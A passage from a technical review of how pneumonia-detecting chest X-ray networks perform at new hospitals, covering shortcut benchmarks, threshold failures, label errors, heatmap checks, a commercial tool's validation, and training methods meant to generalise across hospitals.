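Selection could have made the RSNA images harder or easier to classify overall. Favouring images with pneumonia-like labels made the negatives harder, but it also means that two separate readings found something in the lungs in most of the positives, and such opacities are probably easier to see than average.

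A score higher than 59.9% is possible on the NIH labels, although Mahajan and colleagues call the single-source results an upper bound. CheXNet, which was trained on far more NIH images, had an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia. That would correspond to an accuracy of about 70% on a balanced test set if its scores for sick and healthy patients followed two bell curves of equal width. Part of the gap between the two sources may therefore arise because a network needs more examples to learn from noisy labels. A fair comparison would measure each method against a network trained on as many images as possible from the test hospital.

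### The missing control

Mahajan and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on two sources without the shift and tested on the third. Without that result, there is no way to tell how much of the 18.7-point loss on RSNA comes from the false clue and how much from real differences between the sources. The single-source networks are the closest substitute, but they remove the clue and also train on the test source's own labels, so they don't separate the two effects.

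The benchmark lacks a control without the position shift, which would need only three networks per method and run, each trained on 1,600 images. If ordinary training reached about 70% on RSNA without the shift, the inserted clue would explain most of the loss. If it stayed near 55%, the labels and images would be the cause, and the benchmark would be measuring ordinary dataset shift with a distraction added. A second control would also shift the negative test images. A network that relied on position should then recover much of its accuracy, which would confirm the cause without changing the training.

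The same three researchers, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, reused the dataset, with the shift, in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (2021), which tested whether classifiers that transfer well also leak less about their training data. They measured leakage with a membership inference attack, which uses a network's errors to predict whether a particular image was in its training set. A network usually makes smaller errors on images it has trained on.

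With RSNA or the NIH as the test source, the attack generally worked better on methods that lost more accuracy outside their training data. With CheXpert as the test source, CSD lost more accuracy than MatchDG, but the attack worked about equally well on both. The researchers concluded that transfer and privacy are not directly related. Their preferred explanation is that privacy depends on whether a network has learned the features that cause the label. They could not test this because nobody knows which features of a chest X-ray cause the label. The study also had no version of the X-ray dataset without the shift.

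## What tests at other hospitals have found

Only one of the balanced benchmark's three experiments tests a network on X-rays from a hospital that was not in its training data, and that test has 400 images. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested networks on X-rays from the United States, Spain, Vietnam, Turkey and Bulgaria. Their results differ widely on how well a network trained at one hospital ranks patients at another. The results are more consistent in showing that a threshold chosen at one hospital often fails at another.

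### Seven networks on four collections

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven standard network designs on each of four collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest) and tested every network on all four. They used only PA images, so a difference in view cannot explain the results. They trained the networks to predict six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, enlarged heart, lung cancer and no finding. For each label, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation images from the training collection, then applied it unchanged to the other three collections.

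The researchers undersampled the larger classes before dividing the data, so the test sets are undersampled too. Pneumonia makes up 1,198 of the 14,180 labels left in the CheXpert data (8.4%) and 594 of 31,419 in the NIH data (1.9%), and neither share matches that of a real hospital. Their method, one-sided selection, also tends to remove images close to the boundary between classes, so the internal tests were probably easier than ordinary practice.

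Rafferty and Rajan report averages over the six labels, with no separate scores for pneumonia. The table gives the mean of these averages across the seven networks. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, which averages about 0.17 over these six labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | AUPRC | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
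|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | NIH | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 83% | 73% |
| NIH | CheXpert | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 93% | 20% |
| NIH | PadChest | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 98% | 6% |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 82% | 67% |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 91% | 26% |

The NIH-trained networks ranked the CheXpert patients no better than guessing, and the CheXpert-trained networks did little better on NIH images. The F1 scores are also close to those of a program that flags every image for every label, which would be about 0.28 on the CheXpert data and 0.23 on the NIH data, based on the label counts.

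On PadChest, the NIH-trained networks failed for a different reason. They still ranked the Spanish patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, but the NIH thresholds flagged almost everyone. If the scores of patients with and without a finding followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 would allow a threshold with a sensitivity and specificity of about 74% each. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), which applies tuberculosis thresholds from one X-ray collection to others, warns that a program can keep its sensitivity by calling nearly every image positive and be useless for screening.

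The internal F1 scores are harder to trust. For example, ResNet50 had an F1 of 0.85 on CheXpert, with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79%. Those rates would give an F1 that high only if the finding were present in about 60% of images, but no label in CheXpert is present in much more than a quarter. The fall in F1 between hospitals may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, although the falls in AUC and AUPRC do not depend on the F1 scores.

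Results also varied widely between network designs. Among the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on PadChest, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of training and test collections matters more than the design, but they trained each network only once, so some of the variation between designs may come from chance in training.

### Identifying the collection and checking the labels

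Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which of the four collections an image came from. It was right for 98.5% of images, compared with 25% for random guessing, and had an F1 of 0.993. Nearly all of its errors were on CheXpert images, 89.7% of which it identified correctly. The test used only PA images, so a network can identify the source even when the views match.

Patients' ages also differ between the collections, but these differences alone do not predict how well a network will transfer. In the PA images that Rafferty and Rajan used, 63% of PadChest's patients were over 65, compared with 12% of the NIH's. Within the NIH test set, one network's AUC was 0.94 for patients aged 40 to 64 and 0.61 for those over 65. Despite this, NIH-trained networks ranked PadChest's patients better than those of any other outside collection.

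In the label audit, two radiologists each reviewed 120 CheXpert images and 120 MIMIC-CXR images, 20 for each label, and recorded whether they agreed with the label. For pneumonia, the two radiologists agreed with 7 and 3 of the 20 CheXpert labels (35% and 15%), and with 9 and 8 of the 20 MIMIC-CXR labels (45% and 40%). Agreement across all six labels was between 49% and 59%. The samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for 7 of 20, for example, is about 18% to 57%.

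Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the original reports. At least one radiologist had disagreed with the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the report supported the radiologist in 64 of them. The CheXpert labelling program also produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR, where it marked one image as pneumonia even though the report reads "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

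This result seems to conflict with the average F1 of 0.92 that Chambon and colleagues measured for the same program against radiologists who had read the reports. Part of the difference may come from the sampling, because the audit drew images by their assigned label and so measured how many positive labels are right. Most X-rays do not show pneumonia, so even if the program misreads only a small share of the reports that rule it out, many of its positive labels can be wrong.

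### Good ranking and failed thresholds

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) had much better results with two networks trained on 76,491 NIH images. One was a DenseNet-121, the design used for CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They tested both on 21,834 NIH images of other patients, 720 frontal images from CheXpert's validation and test sets, and 3,000 images from VinDr-CXR, a collection from two hospitals in Hanoi. The labels for the CheXpert and VinDr-CXR images are the consensus of three or five radiologists.

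| External test set | Findings averaged | DenseNet AUC, NIH to external | Transformer AUC, NIH to external |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 8 | 0.857 to 0.824 | 0.844 to 0.803 |
| VinDr-CXR | 10 | 0.829 to 0.893 | 0.817 to 0.886 |

Both studies trained networks on NIH images and tested them on Stanford's, but Rafferty and Rajan found an average AUC of about 0.51, while Chapagai and colleagues found 0.82. Label errors cannot explain much of this gap, because Rafferty and Rajan's CheXpert-trained networks reached 0.81 on the same labels. Undersampling and the choice of findings may contribute. Chapagai and colleagues also varied the brightness and contrast of their training images, which could have made their networks less sensitive to Stanford's contrast processing. Their result is closer to that of Cohen and colleagues, who found in 2020 that detection of enlarged hearts, oedema and effusions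 transferred well between collections. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore possible but probably not typical.

The thresholds transferred much less well than the rankings. Chapagai and colleagues chose each threshold to give the highest F1 on NIH validation images. At Stanford, the DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, or one of 121 cases. Its AUC for oedema there was still 0.83, so it generally gave patients with oedema higher scores than patients without it, but almost all of those scores were below the NIH threshold. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

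Sensitivity can also rise at a new hospital. The transformer found 49.5% of atelectasis cases at the NIH and 70.0% at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan's thresholds also failed mostly by flagging too many patients. A hospital that installs a network with a threshold set elsewhere therefore cannot know in advance whether it will miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms.

For pneumonia, the DenseNet had an AUC of 0.785 on NIH images (95% confidence interval 0.757 to 0.814) and the transformer had 0.780. CheXpert's radiologist-labelled images include only 19 pneumonias, too few for a useful estimate. VinDr-CXR, from Hanoi, has 246 in 3,000 images, or 8.2%, compared with 1.3% at the NIH. Both networks flagged pneumonia about half as often on the Hanoi images as on the NIH images. The DenseNet flagged only 26 of the Hanoi images and the transformer 54, so their sensitivities were at most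 11% and 22%.

The best threshold at the NIH was probably too strict for Hanoi, where pneumonia was more common. If only prevalence had changed, then by the earlier correction formula the odds of pneumonia for any given image would be about seven times as high in Hanoi, and a calibrated probability of 0.10 at the NIH would become 0.44. But a change in prevalence alone does not affect sensitivity, and the oedema result shows that sensitivity can collapse. The scores of sick patients therefore probably changed too, because of differences in the images, the patients or the labels.

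### How cleaner labels can raise a score

Networks trained on X-rays from the NIH hospital in Maryland ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the NIH. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the labels, since five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports. A network that ranks patients equally well at both hospitals will have a lower measured AUC at the one with more wrong labels.

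The size of the effect is easy to calculate if mislabelled images look like others of their true class. Let *p* be the share of positive labels that are right and *q* the share of negative labels that are wrong. A random pair with one positive and one negative label can then contain two images in the right order, two in the reverse order, or two of the same true class, which the network ranks correctly half of the time. Adding these cases gives:

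measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (*p* − *q*)

If the DenseNet's true AUC were 0.893 at both hospitals, label errors would lower its NIH score to 0.829 if *p* − *q* were about 0.84. This would be the case if, for example, 86% of the NIH's positive labels were right and 2% of its negative labels were wrong. Error rates of this size are plausible, so cleaner labels could account for the whole rise.

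For pneumonia the effect could be larger. By the RSNA readers' standard, about 45% of the X-rays that the NIH labels as pneumonia show it, as do about 15% of the rest. If these labeling errors were random, a network with an AUC of 0.90 by that standard would score only 0.62 on the NIH labels. Networks trained on NIH labels score between 0.77 and 0.79 on them, so the errors are not random, and the networks must have learned something about how the NIH's radiologists and software assign the label.

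The images differ as well as the labels. VinDr-CXR contains only PA images of adults, while 38% of the NIH test images are AP views, which are harder to read. CheXpert's test labels are also a radiologists' consensus, but the AUC fell there, and 84% of the images whose view was recorded are AP. A rise in AUC at a new hospital may therefore reflect easier images or better labels, and is weak evidence that the network has improved on its training.

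An earlier external test also probably gave better results than ordinary use would. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tested the ten best available entries in a CheXpert competition on 420 NIH images. The average AUC was 0.897 over five findings, which did not include pneumonia. On four of the five, the models were on average at least as sensitive as radiologists. On the fifth, consolidation, they detected 44.3% of cases and the radiologists 45.6%.

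The test images were a selected set with at least 50 cases of each finding, and each entry combined between 8 and 32 networks. For each finding, the researchers set the models' threshold to match the radiologists' specificity on the test images. The result is good evidence that the models' ranking of images transferred, but little evidence of how they would perform with their original thresholds.

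Cohen and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from label disagreements in the same year. They also measured how often networks trained on different collections made the same predictions. Two networks could disagree about many patients even when both had a good AUC on a test set, or agree closely when both scored badly. Networks trained on the same images with different random starting points had a kappa of only 0.75 to 0.86, roughly the highest agreement one could expect. Cohen and colleagues argue that better labelling software may not solve the problem, because radiologists differ in what they consider a finding and what they think is worth reporting.

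### Heatmaps did not reveal the wrong calls

A common safeguard is to show a heatmap beside each prediction so that a doctor will notice if the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can reveal individual errors at a new hospital, where they would be most useful. False alarms made up 64% of the DenseNet's flags at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi.

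For each flag, they divided the share of the heatmap's total intensity that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A value of 1 means the heat is spread evenly, and a higher value means it is concentrated on the chest. They then used an AUC to measure how well this ratio separated correct flags from wrong ones.

| DenseNet flags | Concentration of the heatmap | Distance of the score from the threshold |
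|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| CheXpert | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.618 | 0.685 |

False positives usually had heatmaps as concentrated on the chest as those of true positives. A false positive often comes from something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so the heatmap still highlights the lungs. For the DenseNet, the heatmap values also add up to the network's score, apart from a constant, before the negative values are removed, so the heatmap is not an independent check on the score.

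Chapagai and colleagues also combined the heatmap measure with the network's confidence, using NIH patients to set the weights. In Hanoi, the combination was worse at detecting wrong flags than confidence alone (an AUC of 0.646 against 0.669). More concentrated heatmaps had been slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct flags. Across both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals for the gain in AUC for wrong flags from adding the measure did not extend above 0.011.

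Confidence was a modest but more dependable signal than heatmap concentration. Keeping only the half of the DenseNet's flags with scores farthest above the threshold lowered the share that were false alarms in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps lowered it only to 50.3%. The discarded half also contains real findings, so a hospital that filtered flags this way would miss some cases. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether radiologists could learn more from the heatmaps than this single measure of concentration captures.

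### From adults to children

Foundation models are large networks that first learn general features from a very large set of images, then adapt to a specific task with fewer labelled examples. This broad training might make them less sensitive to a change of patients. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) tested six foundation models and two ordinary networks in *From Adults to Children*. They adapted all eight to the adult X-rays of VinDr-CXR, then tested them on PediCXR, a collection of children's X-rays, without further training. The labels were pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding.

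The table gives the average AUC over the five labels for six of the models when Inácio and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a final classifier.

| Model | Images it first learned from | Adults | Children | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.131 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.127 |
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.105 |
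| DINOv2 | General images | 0.834 | 0.572 | 0.262 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.807 | 0.392 | 0.414 |
| DenseNet-121 | General images | 0.776 | 0.561 | 0.215 |

Every model's score fell by more than 0.10. BiomedCLIP and DINOv2 had similar scores on adults, but BiomedCLIP scored 0.18 higher on children. BioViL-T had also learned from chest X-rays, but it did worse than guessing on children. Neither a good score on adults nor pretraining on medical images was enough to predict how a model would do on children.

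Inácio and colleagues also retrained the last part of each network, or all of it, on the adult images. The average AUC on children rose from 0.607 with a fixed network to 0.658 with the last part retrained and 0.690 with the whole network retrained. Not every model improved. RAD-DINO stayed near 0.79 in all three settings, while MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did best on children when their networks were left fixed. The fully retrained DenseNet reached 0.664, but with a standard deviation of 0.079 over three runs, so a single training run would be weak evidence of its performance.

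In the experiment by Inácio and colleagues, the adult and child X-rays differed in labelling as well as patient age. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it. A single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray, and the pneumonia label for children combines three kinds of pneumonia. Some findings were also rare in the children, which makes the averages noisy. For pneumonia alone, Inácio and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues, in which the AUC of a network trained on adults fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in children.

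### A commercial tool in four hospitals

Commercial products face the same problem, and hospitals can usually see less of how they work. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR, a Turkish product with the European Union's CE mark for medical devices. The manufacturer says the network was trained on more than 300,000 chest X-rays. The researchers tested it on 940 adults who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. They left the threshold at the manufacturer's default of 0.50.

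The finding closest to pneumonia was "consolidation/opacity". A case counted as positive if CT confirmed the finding and radiologists judged it visible on the X-ray. The tool found 133 of 172 cases (77% sensitivity) and had a specificity of 82%. It also raised 141 false alarms, so 49% of its alarms were correct.

Results varied widely between the hospitals included in these averages. Sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86%, specificity from 73% to 92%, and the share of alarms that were correct from 7% to 72%. The lowest sensitivity and the lowest share of correct alarms must both come from the Istanbul hospital, because no other split fits the published counts. There, the tool found 6 of the 14 cases among 299 patients and raised roughly 75 false alarms.

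Low prevalence explains only part of that result. At the Istanbul hospital's prevalence of 4.7%, about 17% of the tool's alarms would be correct if it had its overall sensitivity and specificity there, but only 7% were. Specificity differed significantly between hospitals. The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and the estimate of 6 of 14 is very uncertain. Each hospital's own radiologists decided which findings were visible, so that standard may also have varied.

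Basar and colleagues had the tool's yes-or-no answers but not the underlying scores, so they could not calculate an AUC or check calibration. The study therefore doesn't show whether the tool ranked the Istanbul patients badly or ranked them well but used the wrong threshold, and these problems have different remedies. All the patients also had a CT for clinical reasons, so the sample probably includes more disease than an ordinary X-ray department sees. Basar and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate such tools locally before using them and monitor them afterwards.

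The study was retrospective, and it did not measure whether the tool helped doctors or patients. Prospective studies, which enrol patients as they arrive, are rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study of lung ultrasound in children as one of the few prospective, multicentre studies. It also highlights a study of a pneumonia network trained on more than 6,000 chest X-rays, which included a prospective pilot. The network's AUC was 0.79, and the researchers examined whether medical residents who used it agreed with one another more than residents without it. Agreement is a limited measure, because residents can agree on a wrong diagnosis.

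### Setting a threshold locally

If a network still ranks patients well at a new hospital but its original threshold no longer works, the hospital can keep the network and choose a new threshold using data from its own patients. *TRUST* (2026) describes a procedure for this in breast cancer screening. The researchers trained a network on one collection of mammograms and applied it to another without changing its weights. They used 20% of the new collection to choose a threshold for each target sensitivity, then applied that threshold once to the other 80%.

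The procedure needs enough local cases. If a hospital divided VinDr-CXR's 3,000 images this way, the 600 tuning images would include about 49 cases of pneumonia. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 49 cases has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. At the NIH's prevalence, finding 49 cases would take about 3,900 labelled images. A hospital could save effort by labelling mainly the images with high scores, but it would also need to label a random sample of the others, weighted to match their true share, to estimate how many cases the network misses.

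Tuning on images from the training hospital is much easier but often does not solve the problem. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a benchmark for pneumonia in children in which choosing the threshold on validation images, instead of using the default 0.5, changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, more than the choice of network design did. The problem remained because the validation images did not match the official test set closely enough. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.172 to 0.169, and widened it in 9 of 26 runs.

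Part of the reason may be that temperature scaling cannot correct for a disease that has become more or less common. It divides the log odds of every prediction by the same number, which can make a network less confident but always keeps a probability above 0.5 above 0.5. The scale-and-shift method of Godau and colleagues can correct for such a change if the hospital knows its own prevalence or has local labels from which to estimate it.

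Rafferty and Rajan kept their thresholds fixed because they think hospitals can rarely recalibrate, while Chapagai and colleagues advise every hospital to reset thresholds on a local sample before use. Which position is reasonable depends on the product. A hospital with access to the scores can change a threshold in an afternoon once it has the labels for that sample. If the tool returns only yes or no, the hospital can measure the errors but needs the manufacturer to correct them.

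Cohen and colleagues object to retraining the network itself on local images. In their experiments, a network trained on all the collections together beat almost every other network, but they attribute this to the network having seen images from the test hospital. They argue that such training mainly teaches a network local labeling habits, which may not match what the images show. Changing a threshold carries less of this risk because it changes only one number for each finding and cannot teach the network a new shortcut.

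A local threshold still depends on the labels used to set it. If a hospital tunes the threshold against its own radiologists' reports, the network will flag about as many patients as those radiologists would call pneumonia by their own definition. Tuning the same network against CT scans or a consensus of readers may give a different threshold. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues suggest that software label each prediction with its source, as in "NIH Pneumonia", so that doctors do not assume it uses their own definition.

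## Training methods meant to survive a change of hospital

A new threshold changes which images a network flags, but not how it ranks patients. Researchers have therefore tried to change the training so that the network relies less on features specific to the hospitals that supplied its images. They compare these methods with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training on pooled images.

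Some researchers test a method against an artificial shortcut, for example by taking most of the pneumonia images from one hospital in training and from another in testing. Others train at some hospitals and test at a new one, keeping the natural differences between them. A test with an artificial shortcut can show that a method removes a known clue, but not that removing it helps at a new hospital. How researchers chose settings, such as when to stop training, also matters. If they used labelled images from the test hospital, they had information that a hospital installing a network usually lacks.

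### Equal batches from every source

The simplest method fills every training batch with equal numbers of images from each source, so that a large collection cannot dominate. Disease rates still differ between sources, so a network can improve its training predictions by recognising which source an image came from.

In a study of balanced sampling, Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021) took 27,520 training images from each of four collections: NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They trained a network on two collections, used the third to decide when to stop training, and tested on the fourth. PadChest was the test collection in two of the six combinations. They trained the network to detect enlarged hearts, effusions, oedema and consolidation, but not pneumonia.

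Balanced batches raised the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 and the AUC for consolidation, the finding closest to pneumonia, from 0.76 to 0.80. The gain was between 0.04 and 0.06 in four combinations and 0.01 or less in the other two.

It is not clear why the method helped. Tetteh and colleagues suggest that an ordinary random batch may come mostly from one source, but their two training sets were the same size, so more than 95% of random batches of 64 would contain between 24 and 40 images from each. They also calculated the error separately for each source. If the network processed the sources separately too, its normalisation layers, which rescale features using the averages of the current batch, could have removed some of the difference in contrast between hospitals. They report only one random seed per combination, so chance may also have contributed.

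Equal batches are not enough to keep a model from relying on a strong shortcut. Mahajan and colleagues used them throughout the balanced three-source benchmark, but the accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way still fell from about 81% on the training sources to 55% on RSNA.

### Hiding the view or the hospital

Janizek and colleagues tried to hide a specific nuisance, meaning a feature of the image that is unrelated to the disease but may be linked to the label. Theirs was the view, AP or PA. The training works as follows:

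1. Train a pneumonia classifier on CheXpert in the ordinary way.
2. Train a small second network, the adversary, to predict the view from the pneumonia score alone.
3. Update the classifier on one batch, so that its own error falls and the adversary's error rises.
4. Train the adversary again on all the data, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

They compared this with three simpler ways of handling the view. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia, averaged over three runs.

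| Training on CheXpert | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary that predicts the view | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View added as an input, then set to its average at the new hospital | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| AP images deleted until pneumonia rates matched | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Images sampled with weights that equalise the rates | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary raised the score by 0.036 at the new hospital and lowered it by 0.044 at the old one. The standard deviation between runs of ordinary training was 0.016, so the gain is probably real. Janizek and colleagues used no MIMIC-CXR images in training and fixed the strength of the penalty instead of tuning it. However, the same program labelled both collections, so the test did not include a change in label definition.

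The method works only if the data include the nuisance variable, here the view. It also forces the pneumonia score to be independent of the view, but if pneumonia is more common in one view, even a perfect detector's score would depend on it. In CheXpert this constraint does little harm, because the pneumonia rates in the two views are 2.1% and 3.9%, and a perfect detector's answers would predict the view with an AUC of only 0.51. At a hospital that takes AP images of its sickest patients, the same constraint could make the network discard real evidence of disease.

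Domain-adversarial training also tries to keep the network from relying on signs of the hospital. A second model, the adversary, predicts from the network's internal features which collection an image came from, and the network is trained to make that prediction fail. When one of the collections is the test hospital's, this is called unsupervised domain adaptation, because it needs images from that hospital but not their labels. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, by Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026), applied it to all 20 training and test pairs from five collections. Three were balanced sets of 6,700 images from RSNA, CheXpert and PadChest, and two were sets of children's X-rays from China and Bangladesh.

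Adaptation raised the mean AUC from 0.830 to 0.866, but two features of the study make these scores look better than a hospital could expect:

- For each adapted network, Hossain and colleagues reported the highest AUC it reached on the labelled test images at any point in training. They acknowledge that this does not estimate how a deployed network would perform.
- The negatives were normal images, which are easier to tell from pneumonia than images of other lung diseases.

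After adaptation, the mean AUC depended more on the test collection than on the training collection. It ranged from 0.762 to 0.968 across test collections, with RSNA highest, and from 0.816 to 0.893 across training collections, with CheXpert highest.

*MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026) describes domain-adversarial training in which the "domains" are artificial changes to the X-rays, such as blur and noise. This may help a network handle images from a poor scanner, but it does not prepare it for different patients or labels.

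### Weighting against a known nuisance

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, treated the border of the X-ray as the nuisance because it carries traces of the hospital's equipment. Their method, NuRD, assumes that only the link between nuisance and label differs from one hospital to another, so images with the same label and nuisance must have the same distribution everywhere.

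They begin by training a network to predict pneumonia from the border alone, then give each image the weight

P(label) / P(label | border)

Suppose half of the images are positive and an image's border suggests a 90% chance of pneumonia. The image's weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 if it is positive and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 if it is negative. Schrouff and colleagues describe the same joint balancing, with the hospital's name in place of the border.

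They then train the pneumonia classifier on the weighted images and penalize it if its internal features and the label together carry information about the border. The penalty is meant to handle features that mix disease and hospital, such as the whiteness of a lung, because weighting alone does not.

Puli and colleagues built a training set that took 90% of its pneumonia images from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of its healthy ones from CheXpert, then reversed the pairing in the test set. Half of the images in each set were positive, so guessing would score 50%. ERM had an accuracy of 89% on held-out images with the training mixture and 37% on the reversed test. NuRD scored 75% and 61%. A version of NuRD that generated artificial images instead of weighting real ones scored 41% on the reversed test.

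The calculation used earlier for the position clue also roughly estimates how much of this shortcut remained. Recognising the hospital gives the right answer for 90% of images in the training mixture and 10% in the reversed one, a difference of 80 points. If the lungs are equally informative in both mixtures, dividing the fall in a network's accuracy by 80 gives the share of images it decided by hospital, which is 65% for ERM and 18% for NuRD.

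Puli and colleagues chose the settings on held-out training images, without using test labels. The test set had only 400 images, so the margin of error is about 5 points. They shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, which may erase faint opacities. They treated a 4-pixel border, 44% of the image, as a nuisance, along with any lung tissue inside it. They did not test the method on X-rays from a third hospital.

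### Features that work the same way everywhere

Invariance methods favour features that predict the label in the same way at every training hospital, and they do not need the nuisance variable to be specified. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best at every hospital. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in average error between hospitals.

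Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) argue in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* that both can fail if an unrecorded factor, such as a patient's wealth or diet, affects both the inputs and the label. A classifier that uses only causes of the label would then not have the lowest error at any hospital. They show that, under certain assumptions, the gradient of its error, which measures how the error changes when the classifier's weights change slightly, would still be the same at every hospital. Their method, DIRM, therefore penalises differences in the gradient between hospitals.

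One experiment compared DIRM with ERM, REx and IRM on NIH images and children's X-rays from Guangzhou. The NIH supplied 90% and 80% of the pneumonia images in the two training sets, but 10% in the test set. Test accuracy was 52.7% for ERM, 57.7% for REx, 58.6% for IRM and 63.1% for DIRM, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theory covers only changes in the same direction as the differences between the training sets. The test meets that condition by design, since all three sets mix data from the same two hospitals. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) object that a test with such overlap examines a change in the mix of patients, not a move to a new hospital. The same objection applies to the test of NuRD.

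DIRM's test accuracy also depends heavily on when the penalty becomes strong. It was 54.1% when this happened after two passes through the data, 63.8% after six and 58.2% after twelve. Bellot and van der Schaar call this sensitivity a possible "significant limitation". They chose their settings on held-out training images, which contain the same shortcut as the rest of the training set, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to when to strengthen the penalty. On three collections of photographs without an added shortcut, DIRM's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ERM's, at 77.5% against 77.4%, 84.6% against 85.6% and 68.4% against 67.9%.

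A more recent method borrows from economics. An instrumental variable affects the input but has no other connection to the outcome, so researchers can use it to separate causes from coincidences. Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, treat the hospital as the instrument and require three conditions:

- The hospital affects the image.
- The hospital does not affect the label except through the image.
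- Among patients of the same age group and sex, the choice of hospital is unrelated to unrecorded factors such as severity.

If these hold, the network's average error among similar patients should be the same at every hospital. A second network searches for violations, which the first is then trained to correct.

Neither of the last two conditions fits the public collections well. The NIH and CheXpert labelling rules treat doubtful reports differently, so the hospital affects the label. Many of the NIH's trial volunteers also had advanced lung disease, which age and sex do not capture. Equal average errors do not rule out a shortcut, because a model that gave every patient the average disease rate for their hospital, age group and sex would have an average error of zero in each group.

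Bai and colleagues trained on two of NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and tested on the third, choosing settings with data from the training hospitals. Their method averaged an AUC of 0.842 over several findings, compared with 0.801 for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A version with a randomised hospital variable reached 0.825, so more than half of the gain did not depend on information about the hospital. They do not report pneumonia separately.

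### Seven methods against ordinary training

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training methods for pneumonia. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest, so the test hospital was new and the differences between datasets occurred naturally. A model could use the source of a training image as a shortcut, because 7.4% of the MIMIC-CXR images had a positive pneumonia label and only 2.5% of the CheXpert images did.

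The researchers chose settings in two ways, first using held-out images from the training hospitals and then using NIH images, which they used for nothing else. They repeated the whole search five times. The table gives the mean AUC for pneumonia on PadChest, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | What it adds to ordinary training | Settings chosen on training hospitals | Settings chosen on NIH |
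|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of the features across hospitals | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.735 (0.017) |
| RVP | Penalises the standard deviation of the hospitals' errors | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.725 (0.051) |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the error at the worst hospital | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.730 (0.034) |
| VREx | Penalises the variance of the hospitals' errors | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.712 (0.034) |
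| IRM | Seeks one final classifier that is best everywhere | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.693 (0.029) |
| IGA | Aligns the gradients across hospitals | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.643 (0.055) |
| MLDG | Rehearses a change of hospital during training | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.578 (0.039) |

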